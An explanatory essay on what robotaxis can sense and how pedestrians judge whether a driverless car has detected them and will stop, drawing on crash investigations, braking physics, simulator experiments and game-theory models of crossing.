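Most robotaxis combine cameras, lidar and radar. Cameras record colour and texture, which lets the car recognise traffic lights and signs. Lidar fires laser pulses and times their return to measure the distance to each point they hit, building up a three-dimensional picture called a point cloud. Radar measures distance with radio waves, in less detail than lidar, but it also measures how fast things are moving and works in rain and fog. Driving Vision News' *Zoox Details 360° Vision System for Robotaxis* (2026) describes these roles for the sensors in the robotaxis of Zoox, an American company, whose software merges the data from all three into one model of the surroundings.

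Driverless car companies state sensor ranges much longer than the distances at a crossing. According to Waymo (2024), its sixth-generation system has 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars, with overlapping views in every direction up to 500 metres away, by day and night. For the previous generation, Waymo's *A suite of sensors means safer rides, safer roads* gives a lidar range of 300 metres and says the cameras can identify a pedestrian more than 500 metres away. *DriverlessEd Chapter 7*, a guide from the robotaxi developer Motional, also gives a range of 300 metres. According to The Robot Report, Zoox's sensors include thermal cameras and cover more than 100 metres.

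A robotaxi travelling at 36 km/h takes ten seconds to cover just 100 metres, so the one 40 metres from the woman has had her within sensor range for some time. Its sensors cover the road behind it just as well. If she waits until it is close because she doubts that it can detect her at 40 metres, she is underestimating what it can see.

But a stated range is a maximum under favourable conditions. Hesai's *OT128*, the product page for a lidar that the Chinese manufacturer sells for robotaxis, gives a range of 200 metres for a dark surface that reflects 10% of the light, and notes that its figures are typical values under specific test conditions. According to China Insights Consultancy's *Industry Report on Global LiDAR Industry* (2025), a Chinese test standard defines "detection range" as the greatest distance at which a lidar detects a target 2 metres by 2.5 metres, with 10% reflectivity,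 more than half the time. That target has about six times the area of a person seen from the front.

Detail also falls quickly with distance. At its finest resolution, the OT128 measures a point every 0.1 degrees horizontally and every 0.125 degrees vertically. At 200 metres, neighbouring points are about 35 centimetres apart horizontally and 44 vertically, so about six land on a person half a metre wide and 1.7 metres tall. At 40 metres, about 140 land on the same person. Six points may be enough to detect an object, but they give the software little information for telling a person from a post.

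In the dark, cameras depend on light from elsewhere, while lidar supplies its own. Waymo (2021) says its lidar can detect a pedestrian a city block away on a dark street on a moonless night. It also cites AAA tests in which systems with only cameras and radar frequently failed to protect pedestrians in the dark. Waymo has an interest in this comparison, and driver-assistance systems from 2021 or earlier are a poor guide to today's robotaxis. But driverless cars still have different sensors. Asterisk's *Seeing Like a Sedan* contrasts a Waymo with a Tesla Cybercab, which has eight cameras and no lidar or radar. A pedestrian who learns that one robotaxi can detect her on an unlit street can't safely assume that another can.

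The effect of bad weather is harder to quantify. Raindrops, fog and splashes reflect laser light, and Hesai's software has to identify those reflections and filter them out. Waymo (2026) describes cleaning systems that keep the cameras clear, lidar that can penetrate heavy spray, and radar that tracks objects in rain and snow when the cameras' view is limited. Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) adds that the company's cars slow down when they detect less grip, and that local conditions determine when they operate. Both sources are Waymo's descriptions of its own product. Waymo claims its 500-metre figure for "a range of weather conditions", but that phrase doesn't specify how far the car can see in heavy snow.

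Waymo's cars also have microphones, which locate sirens before the emergency vehicles come into view. The company gives emergency vehicles and railway crossings as examples of what the microphones pick up. A pedestrian who shouts at a robotaxi, as she might at a driver with an open window, has no particular reason to think it will respond.

### In range, detected, classified, predicted

A pedestrian who thinks "it can see me" may be treating four different things as one. She is in range if she is close enough for the sensors to pick up. The car has detected her if its software registers an object where she is standing. It has classified her correctly if it labels that object as a person. It has predicted that she will cross if it calculates that her path will meet its own. The Robot Report describes similar stages in Zoox's software, which identifies and classifies cars, pedestrians and cyclists,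 tracks their speed and direction, and uses this information to predict where they will go.

A failure at any of the four stages can leave the car driving on, and a pedestrian can't observe any of the stages from the kerb. If the car brakes, she can guess that all four have worked, though it may be braking for something else.

The 2018 crash that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe is the best-documented case of a car that detected a pedestrian and failed at the later stages. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) titled its final report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Herzberg was walking her bicycle across a road at 9:58 p.m., away from any crosswalk. The road was dry and lit by street lights, according to the NTSB's summary of the case. An operator sat in the driver's seat of the Uber test vehicle, which had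 radar, lidar and a camera.

The investigation found that the sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, Smart Cities Dive reports. The car was travelling at 43 mph at that point, according to the NTSB's preliminary report, so she was roughly 108 metres away. But the software never classified her as a pedestrian. It switched her label several times between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, and because its prediction of her path depended on the label, it couldn't work out where she was going. "The system design did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians", the NTSB wrote, as quoted in Streetsblog USA's *Uber's Software Flaws Led to Fatal Crash* (2019).

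The system recognized that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before impact, when the car was about 23 metres from Herzberg. Uber had not designed its braking system to avoid an imminent collision (KPBS, 2019). The operator was watching a video on a mobile device and didn't see her in time (Fortune, 2019). Uber told the NTSB that its revised software would have identified her correctly and started braking more than four seconds before impact.

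On the night of the crash, a pedestrian who believed the car could detect a person in the dark from 100 metres away would have been right. They would still have been wrong to expect it to brake, because detection was only the second of the four stages. Sensor range alone isn't enough to predict whether a car will brake. Uber's vehicle was an experimental one from 2018, and current robotaxis stop for people outside crosswalks every day, so the crash is weak evidence of how often such errors happen now.

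Even when a car classifies a pedestrian correctly, it can miss much of what a driver would notice. *Driverless cars can cause chaos on roads* (Stockholm University, 2024) explains that automated driving systems sort the world into abstract categories such as cars, cyclists and pedestrians. A human driver can tell that someone is running after a bus and is likely to dash into the road without looking. A system that labels this person simply as a pedestrian can predict what they will do only from their position and movement. Software that learns from enough examples of people running could make the same prediction as the driver without a separate category for people chasing buses, so this limit probably varies between systems and may be shrinking.

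### What can a parked car hide?

Cameras, lidar and radar all need a clear line of sight, as Guidehouse Insights' *Automated Driving Isn't Magic and Shouldn't Be Treated as Such* points out, so none of them can detect a person behind a solid object. Some of Schwartz and Gronier's participants hoped that the cars would detect hidden pedestrians anyway, but a robotaxi that relies on its own sensors can't. Mounting the sensors higher helps a little. Zoox puts them high on the corners of its vehicle, which the company says lets the car see around corners better than a human driver, according to Driving Vision News. A high sensor may see over the bonnet of a parked hatchback, but it can't see a child behind a van.

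People have the same limitation, but they remember what has gone out of sight. A driver who watches a child run behind a parked van expects the child to come out at the other end. The consultancy Guidehouse Insights argues that robotaxis from the American company Cruise lacked this ability, which psychologists call object permanence. In October 2023, a human hit-and-run driver struck a pedestrian, and a Cruise robotaxi then ran her over and dragged her. Once she had passed out of sight in front of the other car, the robotaxi seemed to lose all record of her. This is the consultancy's interpretation of details from the investigation, and other companies' software may track hidden people better.

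The car's memory doesn't help if it has never seen the person. On 23 January 2026, during the morning drop-off at an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, a Waymo robotaxi hit a child who had stepped into the street from behind an SUV. KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* reports Waymo's account that the car detected the child and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact. The child had minor injuries and walked to the sidewalk. Federal regulators opened an investigation.

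The distance that a car needs to stop is

v·t + v²/(2a)

where v is its speed, t is the delay before the brakes act, and a is the rate at which it then slows down. The first term is the distance it covers during the delay, and the second is the distance it covers while braking. 17 mph is 7.6 metres per second. Waymo's delay and braking rate are not in its account, so the table assumes them: half a second for a computer, one and a half seconds for a human driver, and braking at 7 metres per second squared on a dry road or 4 on a wet one.

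| Speed | Assumed delay | Assumed braking | Distance during delay | Distance while braking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 mph | 0.5 s | 7 m/s² | 3.8 m | 4.1 m | 7.9 m |
| 17 mph | 0.5 s | 4 m/s² | 3.8 m | 7.2 m | 11.0 m |
| 17 mph | 1.5 s | 7 m/s² | 11.4 m | 4.1 m | 15.5 m |
| 36 km/h (22 mph) | 0.5 s | 7 m/s² | 5.0 m | 7.1 m | 12.1 m |

On the first row's assumptions, a car travelling at 17 mph can't avoid anyone who comes into view less than 7.9 metres ahead and stays in its path, whether its sensors reach 100 metres or 500. Suppose the car passes one metre from a parked SUV and a pedestrian steps out from behind the SUV at 1.4 metres per second without pausing. She crosses that metre in 0.7 seconds, during which the car covers 5.4 metres. If the car was 5.4 metres away when she came into view, it will hit her even if it detects her, classifies her and predicts her movement perfectly.

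If the Santa Monica car braked at 7 metres per second squared, it took 3.6 metres to slow from 17 mph to 6 mph and would have needed 4.1 metres to stop, so it was about half a metre short. If it began braking half a second after the child came into view, the child was about 7.4 metres ahead when first visible. A car travelling at 16 mph would just have stopped within that distance.

Waymo said that, according to its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit the child at about 14 mph. If that driver started at the same speed as the car and braked equally hard, this would mean braking about 0.3 seconds later than the car did, which is plausible. The comparison seems to take the speed of 17 mph as given, though. An attentive driver might have slowed down on seeing children and parked cars outside a school, and driving even one or two mph slower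 would have mattered. But Billy Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco who studies automated vehicles, told KQED that Waymos keep to the speed limit in school zones, unlike many people, and that the collision would have been much more severe at a higher speed.

By the same formula, with the same half-second delay and dry-road braking, the Uber vehicle in the Tempe crash needed about 36 metres to stop from 43 mph. It detected Herzberg at about 108 metres, three times that distance, but travelled most of the extra distance while its software was still trying to classify her. Better software could have prevented that crash. The Santa Monica car had no such margin, so avoiding its collision would have required a lower speed or a clearer view.

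### Do people expect too much of the sensors, or too little?

A pedestrian who overestimates the sensors may step out from behind a van because she believes the robotaxi has already detected her. Another may underestimate the sensors and stand at the kerb on a dark street, waving her phone at a car that detected her several seconds ago.

A pedestrian who assumes that a driverless car sees as a person does will underestimate it in some situations and overestimate it in others. She will underestimate how far away it can detect her, how well it can detect her in the dark, and how much it covers to the sides and rear. These mistakes mostly just delay her. She will be right that the car can't see through a parked van, since a driver couldn't either. Her assumption is most dangerous when she expects the car to interpret what it detects as a person would, by recognizing someone pushing a bicycle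 across the road or remembering someone who has just gone out of sight.

The experimental evidence is stronger for underestimation than for overestimation. Most people in Thellman and Ziemke's first experiment would have underestimated a robot that could see through an opaque curtain. But the experiment used video of a humanoid, and no robotaxi can see through opaque curtains. The matching test for overestimation, which used a transparent curtain, was inconclusive. The evidence that people overestimate what cars can see is weaker, and includes the focus groups' hopes about hidden pedestrians.

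Mersinger's survey covers real cars, but it compares drivers' beliefs about sensing with the behaviour they expect, not with what the cars detect. To measure either error at the kerb, researchers would have to ask pedestrians whether an approaching robotaxi has detected them and check their answers against the car's log. A manufacturer's stated range can't replace the log, because a pedestrian 40 metres away beside a parked van may be within range but hidden from every sensor.

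## How do pedestrians judge whether and when the car will stop?

A pedestrian has to judge from a car's speed, distance and braking whether it will stop. These cues change as she watches, so she has to update her judgment several times in the few seconds she has.

### Equal arrival times, unequal braking

Time to arrival (T = d / v, distance over speed) assumes that the car holds its speed. To stop within the distance d instead, the car has to brake at a steady rate of at least

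a = v² / (2d)

Suppose two cars are both three seconds away, one at 30 mph and the other at 15 mph.

| Speed | Distance | Time to arrival | Braking needed now | Braking needed if the car waits one second | Braking needed if it waits two seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13.4 m/s | 40.2 m | 3 s | 2.23 m/s² | 3.35 m/s² | 6.70 m/s² |
| 6.7 m/s | 20.1 m | 3 s | 1.12 m/s² | 1.68 m/s² | 3.35 m/s² |

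Because d = vT, the braking needed is also v / (2T), so for cars with the same arrival time it is proportional to speed. A pedestrian who considers only arrival time would treat these two cars alike, although the faster one has to brake twice as hard to stop for her. The table also shows why waiting helps her judge whether a car will stop. If the faster car still hasn't braked with one second left, it needs nearly all the grip of a dry road to stop, and she can safely conclude that it won't.

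### What the eye can pick up

Pedestrians don't measure a car's speed in metres per second, and they may not need to. *Deceleration parameters as implicit communication signals for pedestrians' crossing decisions* (Tian, Tzigieras and colleagues, 2023) describes an alternative that goes back to the psychologist David Lee's 1976 theory of braking and uses only the size of the car's image in the pedestrian's eye and how fast that image grows.

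A car 1.8 metres wide and 40.2 metres away fills about 2.6 degrees of the pedestrian's view. At 13.4 metres per second, its image grows by about 0.85 degrees per second. Dividing the angle by its rate of growth gives the time to arrival, called tau, which here is about three seconds. The slower car at 20.1 metres fills about twice the angle and grows twice as fast, so its tau is also three seconds.

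Tau-dot is the rate at which tau itself changes. If the car brakes at rate a, then

tau-dot = (d × a) / v² − 1

Tau-dot is the rate at which the car's time to arrival, d / v, changes, where d is its distance from the pedestrian and v is its speed. If the car brakes with constant deceleration a, tau-dot equals d × a / v² − 1. When the car holds its speed, a is zero and tau-dot is −1, because the time to arrival falls by one second every second. A braking car will stop in time if its stopping distance, v² / (2a), is no greater than d. This means d × a / v² must be at least ½, so tau-dot must be at least −½.

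Tau-dot separates adequate from inadequate braking at any speed, which the braking rate alone can't do. If both cars brake at 1.12 metres per second squared, the slower one has a tau-dot of −0.5 and stops just as it reaches the pedestrian. The faster one has a tau-dot of −0.75 and is still travelling at 9.5 metres per second, or 21 mph, when it reaches her.

Whether people actually use tau-dot is less certain. Tian and colleagues call tau a contentious cue and didn't test it against its rivals.

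### What people in the Leeds simulator believed

Tian and colleagues tested 30 people aged 20 to 67 in a walk-in simulator at the University of Leeds. Projectors cover its walls and floor with a street that shifts as the participant's head moves. Participants stood beside a one-lane road, 4.2 metres wide, with no marked crossing. A blue saloon with nobody inside approached in silence at 25, 40 or 55 km/h, starting either three or six seconds away. It held its speed, braked steadily from the start, or held its speed for a while and then braked harder. When it braked, it stopped 2.5 metres from the participant. The combinations of speed, starting time and braking pattern made 18 scenarios.

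Participants went through each scenario twice and crossed if they felt safe. After a break, they watched clips of the same scenarios, each cut off at one of four points, and said whether the car was stopping for them or keeping its speed and passing. They also rated their confidence from 1 to 9. Each participant judged 72 clips, giving 2,160 judgements in total.

People said "stopping" more often when the car was braking, when it was further away in time, and when it was slow. Speed had this effect even when the car wasn't braking. When the car approached at a steady 25 km/h from six seconds away, nearly 90% of people said after the shortest clip that it was giving way. From three seconds away, 65% did. The three-second approach almost exactly matches the slower car in the table above. In one of the late-braking scenarios, a clip ended a quarter of a second before the braking began, and about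 94% said the car was stopping.

Low speed is a reasonable cue, since a slow car can stop easily and cars that are about to stop are usually slow. But a robotaxi driving at a steady 25 km/h will look to many people as though it is yielding. Tian and colleagues advise developers to have automated vehicles brake early and avoid approaching pedestrians at a constant low speed.

People recognised that a car was stopping more readily when it braked early and gently than when it braked late and hard. From 55 km/h and six seconds away, the early-braking car slowed at 1.3 metres per second squared and the late-braking one at 3.1. The difference held even in clips that ended at similar values of tau-dot. Tian and colleagues suggest that people add up evidence over time, so a long stretch of mild braking convinces them more than a short stretch of hard braking.

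### When the belief matters for crossing

The crossings in the same experiment fell into two clusters. Some people set off almost as soon as the car appeared, and others waited until it had stopped or nearly stopped.

People who crossed early seem to have judged the car's distance rather than whether it would stop. Each scenario had 60 trials. When the car started six seconds away at 25 km/h, 31 or 32 trials ended in an early crossing, whether or not the car was going to brake. At 55 km/h, 37 to 44 did. Higher speed made people more likely to cross early, although it made them less likely to believe that the car was stopping. A faster car is farther away at the same time to arrival, which would explain the earlier crossings if people were judging distance. This does no harm if they clear the road in time, but if someone trips halfway, a faster car has to brake harder.

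Pedestrians who waited were more likely to cross before the car had completely stopped if it had approached slowly or braked early. Under the same conditions, people were also quicker to judge that the car was stopping.

The mistaken belief about slow, steady cars did not lead people into the road. Almost nobody crossed in front of a car that held its speed from three seconds away, and none of the crossings in front of steady cars came late in the approach. As the car got closer without slowing, people became less likely to judge that it was stopping, in time for them to stay on the pavement. These participants had only one car in one lane to watch and nothing else to do, so people may take longer to correct the mistake on a real street.

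### Inferring from the braking alone

Tzigieras (2025), in *Cognitive Mechanisms of Behaviour Estimation*, used the same data to investigate what calculation could turn these cues into a belief. He converted each answer and its confidence rating into a percentage belief that the car was stopping. "Stopping" with a confidence of 9 became 100%, "passing" with a confidence of 9 became 0%, and either answer with a confidence of 1 became 50%. He then averaged the beliefs of all 30 people for each of the 72 clips and built three models to reproduce the averages.

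His observation model adapts work by the cognitive scientist Chris Baker and colleagues, who had people guess where animated figures in a maze were heading. The pedestrian starts at 50% and revises her belief with every new glimpse of tau-dot, using Bayes' rule:

new belief = (old belief × S) / (old belief × S + (1 − old belief) × N)

S is the probability of seeing that tau-dot if the car is stopping, and N is the probability of seeing it if the car is not. Each comes from a bell curve. In the best-fitting version, the stopping curve was centred on −0.5 and the not-stopping curve on −1, the values that Lee's theory gives.

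With a standard deviation of 1 for each of those curves, a tau-dot of −0.5 is 1.13 times as probable if the car is stopping as if it isn't. One such observation raises the pedestrian's estimate of the probability that the car is stopping from 50% to 53%. Ten in a row raise it to 78%, and twenty to 92%. Tian and colleagues proposed that pedestrians build up evidence gradually in this way.

Tzigieras measured how well the model matched people's beliefs with a rank correlation and an error. A correlation of 1 would mean that the model ranked all 72 clips in the same order as people did. The error is the typical difference, in percentage points, between the belief the model predicted and the belief people held. A version that used the plain braking rate had a correlation of 0.70 and an error of 33 points, while a version that used tau-dot had a correlation of 0.88 and an error of 20 points. Pedestrians'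 beliefs thus track whether the braking is sufficient better than they track how hard it is.

The observation model fails when the car isn't braking. Tau-dot is then −1 at every speed and distance, so the model gives the same curve for all six steady-speed scenarios, but people's beliefs in those scenarios differed widely from the start.

### Inferring from what a driver would want

Tzigieras's value model supposes that the pedestrian puts herself in the driver's place and asks which action would pay off better. He took the idea from earlier work by Gustav Markkula and colleagues. The driver's reward at each moment is

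reward = g × speed − k × braking² + c

Here g is how much the driver values making progress, k is how unpleasant braking is, and c is a reward for being polite to a waiting pedestrian. If the driver carries on, there is no braking and no politeness, so only the first term counts. If the driver stops, the braking term uses the rate needed to halt about 2.5 metres short of her. Adding up the rewards over the next three seconds gives a total for each action, E(stop) and E(go). The pedestrian's belief that the car is stopping is then

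belief = e^(B × (E(stop) + M)) / (e^(B × (E(stop) + M)) + e^(B × E(go)))

B sets how sharply the pedestrian's belief that the car will stop responds to a difference between the totals, E(stop) and E(go). M is a standing bias towards expecting a stop. If E(stop) + M equals E(go), she thinks the car is 50% likely to stop.

This explains why people believe slow cars are stopping. The faster car in the table must brake twice as hard, and because the penalty depends on the square of the braking, stopping causes its driver about four times as much discomfort. It also loses more speed. A pedestrian who reasons this way will expect the slower car to stop even before she sees it brake.

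The value model reached a correlation of 0.98 and an error of 6.8 points. It is weakest at the end of a stop, when people are most certain. When the car is barely moving, neither carrying on nor stopping is worth much, so the two totals are nearly equal and the model's prediction becomes uncertain.

### Combining the two, and testing them on new approaches

The combined model adds the two kinds of evidence, each with its own weight:

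total evidence = w₁ × evidence from tau-dot + w₂ × evidence from rewards

The tau-dot part is now a running sum of logarithms of the probabilities S and N, in which older observations can count for less. If all observations count equally, this is Bayes' rule written as addition. The rewards have more influence while the car is far away and tau-dot provides little information, and tau-dot has more influence as the car comes to a halt. The error fell to 5.1 points.

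A model with twelve adjustable parameters should fit better than one with five, but it may be fitting chance patterns in the data. Tzigieras checked for this by fitting each model to ten randomly chosen participants and testing it on the rest, repeating the process 1,000 times. The observation model was clearly the worst. The combined model tended to have smaller errors than the value model, but the two ranges overlapped, and he did not treat the difference as settled.

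He then ran a second experiment with 30 people and 20 scenarios, at 20, 40 and 60 km/h. Some scenarios repeated the earlier ones. In others the car braked in two stages, as drivers often do, or slowed early and then drove on without stopping. This last manoeuvre is the hardest test because people's belief that the car would stop rose and then fell, a pattern that was new to all the models.

| Model | Adjustable numbers | Error, first experiment | Error, second experiment, old settings | Error after refitting M only | Error after refitting everything |
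|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | 7 | 15.3 | 19.0 | 19.0 | 16.8 |
| Value | 5 | 6.8 | 10.6 | 9.2 | 8.4 |
| Combined | 12 | 5.1 | 8.7 | 6.7 | 6.0 |

(Errors are in percentage points of belief. The observation model here is a later version than the one with an error of 20 points.)

The most impressive result is in the second column of errors, where the combined model came within nine points of people's average beliefs without any adjustment. Overfitted models usually do much worse on new data. The combined model overestimated people's belief that the car would stop when it slowed and then drove on, and the value model alone generally did better in those cases. Lowering M mostly removed this overestimate.

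These results are strong evidence that speed, distance and braking all affect whether pedestrians believe a car will stop, but weaker evidence that pedestrians work out what a driver wants. The value model uses speed and distance, but the observation model doesn't, and that difference alone could explain much of the value model's advantage. Someone who had learned from experience that slow and distant cars tend to stop would give much the same ratings without considering anyone's discomfort. Comparing the three models can't rule out this explanation because none of them represents it.

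The individual numbers are hard to interpret too. Tzigieras found that many combinations of values fitted about equally well, so the best-fitting value of k doesn't measure how much people think drivers dislike braking. An average belief of 75% could mean that everybody was fairly sure, or that three-quarters were certain and the rest were certain of the opposite.

### Which parts are prior knowledge?

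The components of these models fit the distinction between mental model and situation model. The belief that rises and falls as the car approaches belongs to the situation model. The fixed numbers represent the mental model that the pedestrian brings with her: the typical tau-dot of a stopping car, the driver's supposed wishes (g, k and c), and the bias M. The models also assume that the car will either stop for her or pass her, so they can't account for a car that is slowing to turn or to let a passenger out.

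M appears to depend on circumstances. Refitting M alone improved the combined model about three-quarters as much as refitting all twelve parameters, and lowered M from 6.3 to 4.6. People in the second experiment were a little less inclined to expect the car to stop, even in the scenarios that both experiments shared. They may have grown wary after seeing cars slow down and then drive on, or they may have been a more cautious group.

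Tzigieras assumes these numbers would be the same for a driverless car. He argues that people have a lifetime's experience of drivers and will project the same wishes, including politeness, onto a computer. His experiments can't test this. The simulated car had no driver, but he deliberately didn't tell participants that it was automated, and he didn't compare it with a car that had a driver.

The typical tau-dot values should carry over to driverless cars, because the physics of stopping is the same whoever brakes, but the wishes that pedestrians attribute to the driver might not. A pedestrian could reasonably think that a robotaxi is in no hurry, which lowers g, or that an empty one has no passengers to jolt, which lowers k. Either belief would make her expect it to stop more often. A belief that robotaxis always yield could be represented by c or M. Ratings couldn't be used to tell which,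 because in the current equations each adds a constant amount to the evidence for stopping, so a belief that cars are polite has the same effect as a habit of expecting stops.

The models also leave out detection. They treat the driver as knowing that the pedestrian is there, and for a driverless car this is one of the things she is least sure of. A fuller version might multiply two beliefs:

chance it stops for her = chance it has detected her × chance it stops if it has

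If a pedestrian thinks there is a 70% chance that a car has detected her and a 90% chance that it will stop if it has, she should expect it to stop 63% of the time, assuming that it drives on if it hasn't detected her. Researchers could look for differences in these estimates by showing people identical clips of an approaching car with different labels, as Gill and colleagues did with their clips of Vancouver crosswalks.

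### Crossing without guessing at intentions

A pedestrian may be able to decide when to cross without any theory of the driver, by crossing whenever the car's time to arrival exceeds her critical gap, the shortest gap she will accept. Statistical versions of this gap-acceptance rule replace the threshold with a probability of crossing that depends on the time to arrival, the car's speed and how long she has waited. In evidence-accumulation models, noisy impressions of the traffic build up until they reach a threshold and she steps out.

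In *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations*, Wang, Ebel and colleagues (2026) had a simulated pedestrian learn to cross by trial and error. It receives noisy estimates of the distance, speed and acceleration of the two nearest vehicles in each lane, up to 70 metres away, but has no representation of what a driver or car intends. Every 0.3 seconds it chooses to stop, walk, run or step back, and its body responds about a third of a second later. It gains 40 points for reaching the other side and loses 120 if a vehicle hits it, 3 for coming within three metres of a vehicle, and 0.02 for every tenth of a second.

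It nevertheless behaved as though it could read intentions. Like people in an earlier experiment, it started crossing sooner when a yielding car had approached slowly, and when the car stopped eight metres away rather than four. It was also more likely to accept a gap in front of a faster car than a slower one when both would take the same time to arrive. It hesitated more in dense traffic, and sometimes stepped out and then retreated.

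When Wang and colleagues trained their model, they switched off yielding to pedestrians, so the cars slowed down only for traffic lights, congestion or one another. The model could not learn from them that cars give way to people, yet it still came to treat a slowing car as an opportunity to cross. Crossing early in front of a slowing car is therefore poor evidence that a pedestrian has thought about what the driver wants.

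The simulated pedestrian resembles people only loosely, however. For most behaviours, Wang and colleagues checked only the direction of the effect, not its size. A vehicle hit the simulated pedestrian in 7.5% of 10,000 attempts, much better than the 23.3% for the standard pedestrian in the same driving simulator, but catastrophic on a real street. The scoring probably contributes to this collision rate, because crossing at once scores better than never crossing unless the chance of a collision is above roughly 30%, and few real pedestrians would accept such odds.

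The Leeds results suggest that people use both methods. Those who crossed early behaved as a gap rule would predict, and those who waited acted in line with their beliefs about whether the car was stopping. If a pedestrian is only judging a gap, it doesn't matter to her who is driving, as long as the car moves the same way. Her mental model of automation matters when the gap is too short and she needs the car to stop.

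### When a machine's timing misleads

All of these cues, including time to arrival and tau-dot, depend on the car's motion, so a pedestrian can't use them to judge how long a stopped car will stay still. With a human driver, she relies on timing instead. A driver who has stopped and doesn't pull away within a second or so is usually offering her the right of way.

A pause by a driverless car may not mean what a human driver's pause would. Stockholm University's *Timing challenge for self-driving cars* describes video research led by Barry Brown, a professor of human–computer interaction, who filmed self-driving cars in the United States. At intersections where drivers from four directions take turns, the cars pull up, stop, and then wait a very long time before moving. Sometimes they set off at the same moment as another car and stop again. Brown says that people are left asking "Is it going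 or not?"

Brown's colleague Hannah Pelikan, of Linköping University, spent long periods riding and filming self-driving shuttle buses. Her recordings include buses that stopped suddenly in front of people in a hurry. Stopping may be the safest choice technically, but Pelikan argues that interaction between people has no "time-out mode", and that a stop that only signals uncertainty can create a new problem. People nearby treat the stop as part of the interaction and try to work out its purpose.

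Brown and Pelikan looked for moments when interaction broke down, so their work explains how these misunderstandings arise but not how common they are. The intersection examples also involve other drivers rather than pedestrians, though a pedestrian who misreads a hesitating robotaxi is at greater risk than a driver who does the same.

A dispute in San Francisco shows how differently two parties can interpret the same stop. *Father Says Waymo Car Nearly Hit Toddler Who Fell In Noe* (Maxwell, 2026) retells a San Francisco Chronicle report of an incident in late August 2026. Ben Fisher was crossing Sanchez Street in Noe Valley with his two-year-old daughter when she fell, just as a Waymo robotaxi that had been waiting at a stop sign began to move into the intersection. Fisher rushed forward with her stroller and put himself between the car and the child, and the car stopped about 13 feet (four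 metres) away. He believed he had narrowly saved her, and said, "I think my child could have very easily been killed."

Waymo said that its sensors had detected them both and that the car had already stopped before Fisher pushed the stroller in front of it. Fisher said that the car appeared to have detected them and was displaying a signal that it was yielding to pedestrians, but that he didn't wait to see whether it would.

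Waymo's account is physically plausible. A car that has just set off might be moving at three metres per second. With a half-second delay and hard braking on a dry road, it could stop in about two metres. But Fisher had to judge the car by its motion, and a car that is speeding up has a tau-dot below −1, which is even stronger evidence against a stop than a steady speed. Braking would have reassured him, but it could only come later, and at such a low speed it would have lasted less than half a second.

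His intervention doesn't show that he expected the car to hit her, either. Even if he had been 95% sure that it would stop, a one-in-twenty chance of losing his daughter would have been reason enough to move. The two accounts conflict only over whether the car stopped before or after he stepped in, which its recordings should show. If it stopped before, he was looking at a stationary car that had pulled away from a standstill moments earlier, and he couldn't know that it wouldn't do so again.

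## What rules do pedestrians expect the car to follow, and does it follow them?

A robotaxi that has detected a pedestrian and has room to stop may still drive past her, depending on the rules in its software. Her decision to step out depends on what she believes those rules are. The simplest belief is that a driverless car always yields to everyone. Participants in Schwartz and Gronier's focus groups wanted this, and the planning researcher Adam Millard-Ball has worked out how such cars might affect cities.

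### A game of chicken

Millard-Ball (2016), in *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, compares a crossing to the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A pedestrian and a driver both want to go first, and neither wants a collision. On most streets the pedestrian gives way even when she has priority, because a collision would hurt her far more and she can't rule out that the driver is drunk or distracted. A driverless car can't be drunk or distracted, and Millard-Ball assumes that it obeys the law. A pedestrian who is sure of this can cross when she likes, and may only need to step into the street to make the car slow down.

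*Autonomous cars, pedestrians, and the game of chicken* (2019), a post on an economics blog, assigns numerical payoffs to each outcome of the game. The first number in each cell is the pedestrian's payoff, and the second is the car's.

| | Car stops | Car drives on |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crosses | 3, 1 | −5, −3 |
| Pedestrian waits | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

The pedestrian does better by waiting (1) than by crossing (−5) if the car drives on, but better by crossing (3) than by waiting (0) if it stops. The same reasoning applies to the car. The game therefore has two Nash equilibria, meaning pairs of choices in which neither side could do better by changing its own choice alone: the pedestrian crosses and the car stops, or she waits and the car goes. The payoffs don't favour either equilibrium, so traffic rules and local habits usually settle who goes first.

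Now suppose the pedestrian knows the car will always stop. The right-hand column no longer matters to her, so she compares 3 with 0 and always crosses. The car then gets 1 every time and never 3.

Bjørnskau, Aasvik and colleagues (2023), in *"Game over" for autonomous shuttles in mixed traffic?*, distinguish chicken from a similar game called Leader. In both games, each side most wants to go while the other yields, and least wants both to go. But a chicken player would rather have both sides stop than give way alone, while a Leader player would rather give way alone than have both stop. By this definition, the blog's table describes a Leader game, because the pedestrian gets 1 if she lets the car pass and 0 if both stop.

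Bjørnskau and colleagues think that most road users have Leader preferences, since a standoff wastes time. Millard-Ball's conclusion holds in either game, because anyone who is certain the other side will yield should go first. But in a Leader game, a pedestrian also benefits when a car makes it clear early that it won't stop.

Millard-Ball expects cars that always yield to pedestrians to be slow in busy city centres. UC Santa Cruz's *Pedestrians may run rampant in a world of self-driving cars* quotes him comparing the passenger's experience to driving along a street full of five-year-olds with no adults around. Scientific American's *How Pedestrians Will Defeat Autonomous Vehicles* describes the three futures he considers: pedestrians might take over city centres, governments might hold them back with fences and fines, or people might keep driving themselves because pedestrians still give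 way to human drivers.

### What the argument assumes

The argument holds only if the car has detected the pedestrian and has room to stop. Millard-Ball states the second condition. The pedestrian must also be able to tell that the car is driverless, and no human driver can be approaching in the next lane. She must care more about saving time than about being considerate, and she must not expect a fine.

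The most doubtful assumption is that the software will make the car avoid all contact with pedestrians. Maclean's expected this in *The war between autonomous cars and pedestrians* because Volvo and Google had said they would accept legal liability for collisions involving their vehicles. The blog post likewise equates always giving way with always avoiding a collision where possible.

Avoiding collisions and yielding to people waiting to cross are different rules. A car that brakes for anybody in its path can still drive past someone waiting at the kerb, since it won't hit her if she stays there. She can make such a car stop by walking in front of it, but it won't stop to let her cross while she waits. If she has watched robotaxis brake for people already in the road, she has good evidence that they avoid collisions but much weaker evidence that they yield.

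### How sure does she have to be?

In the blog's payoff table, a collision is less than twice as bad for the pedestrian as crossing promptly is good. With those numbers, she should cross if she thinks the car is more than two-thirds likely to stop. With a realistic payoff for the collision, the threshold is much higher.

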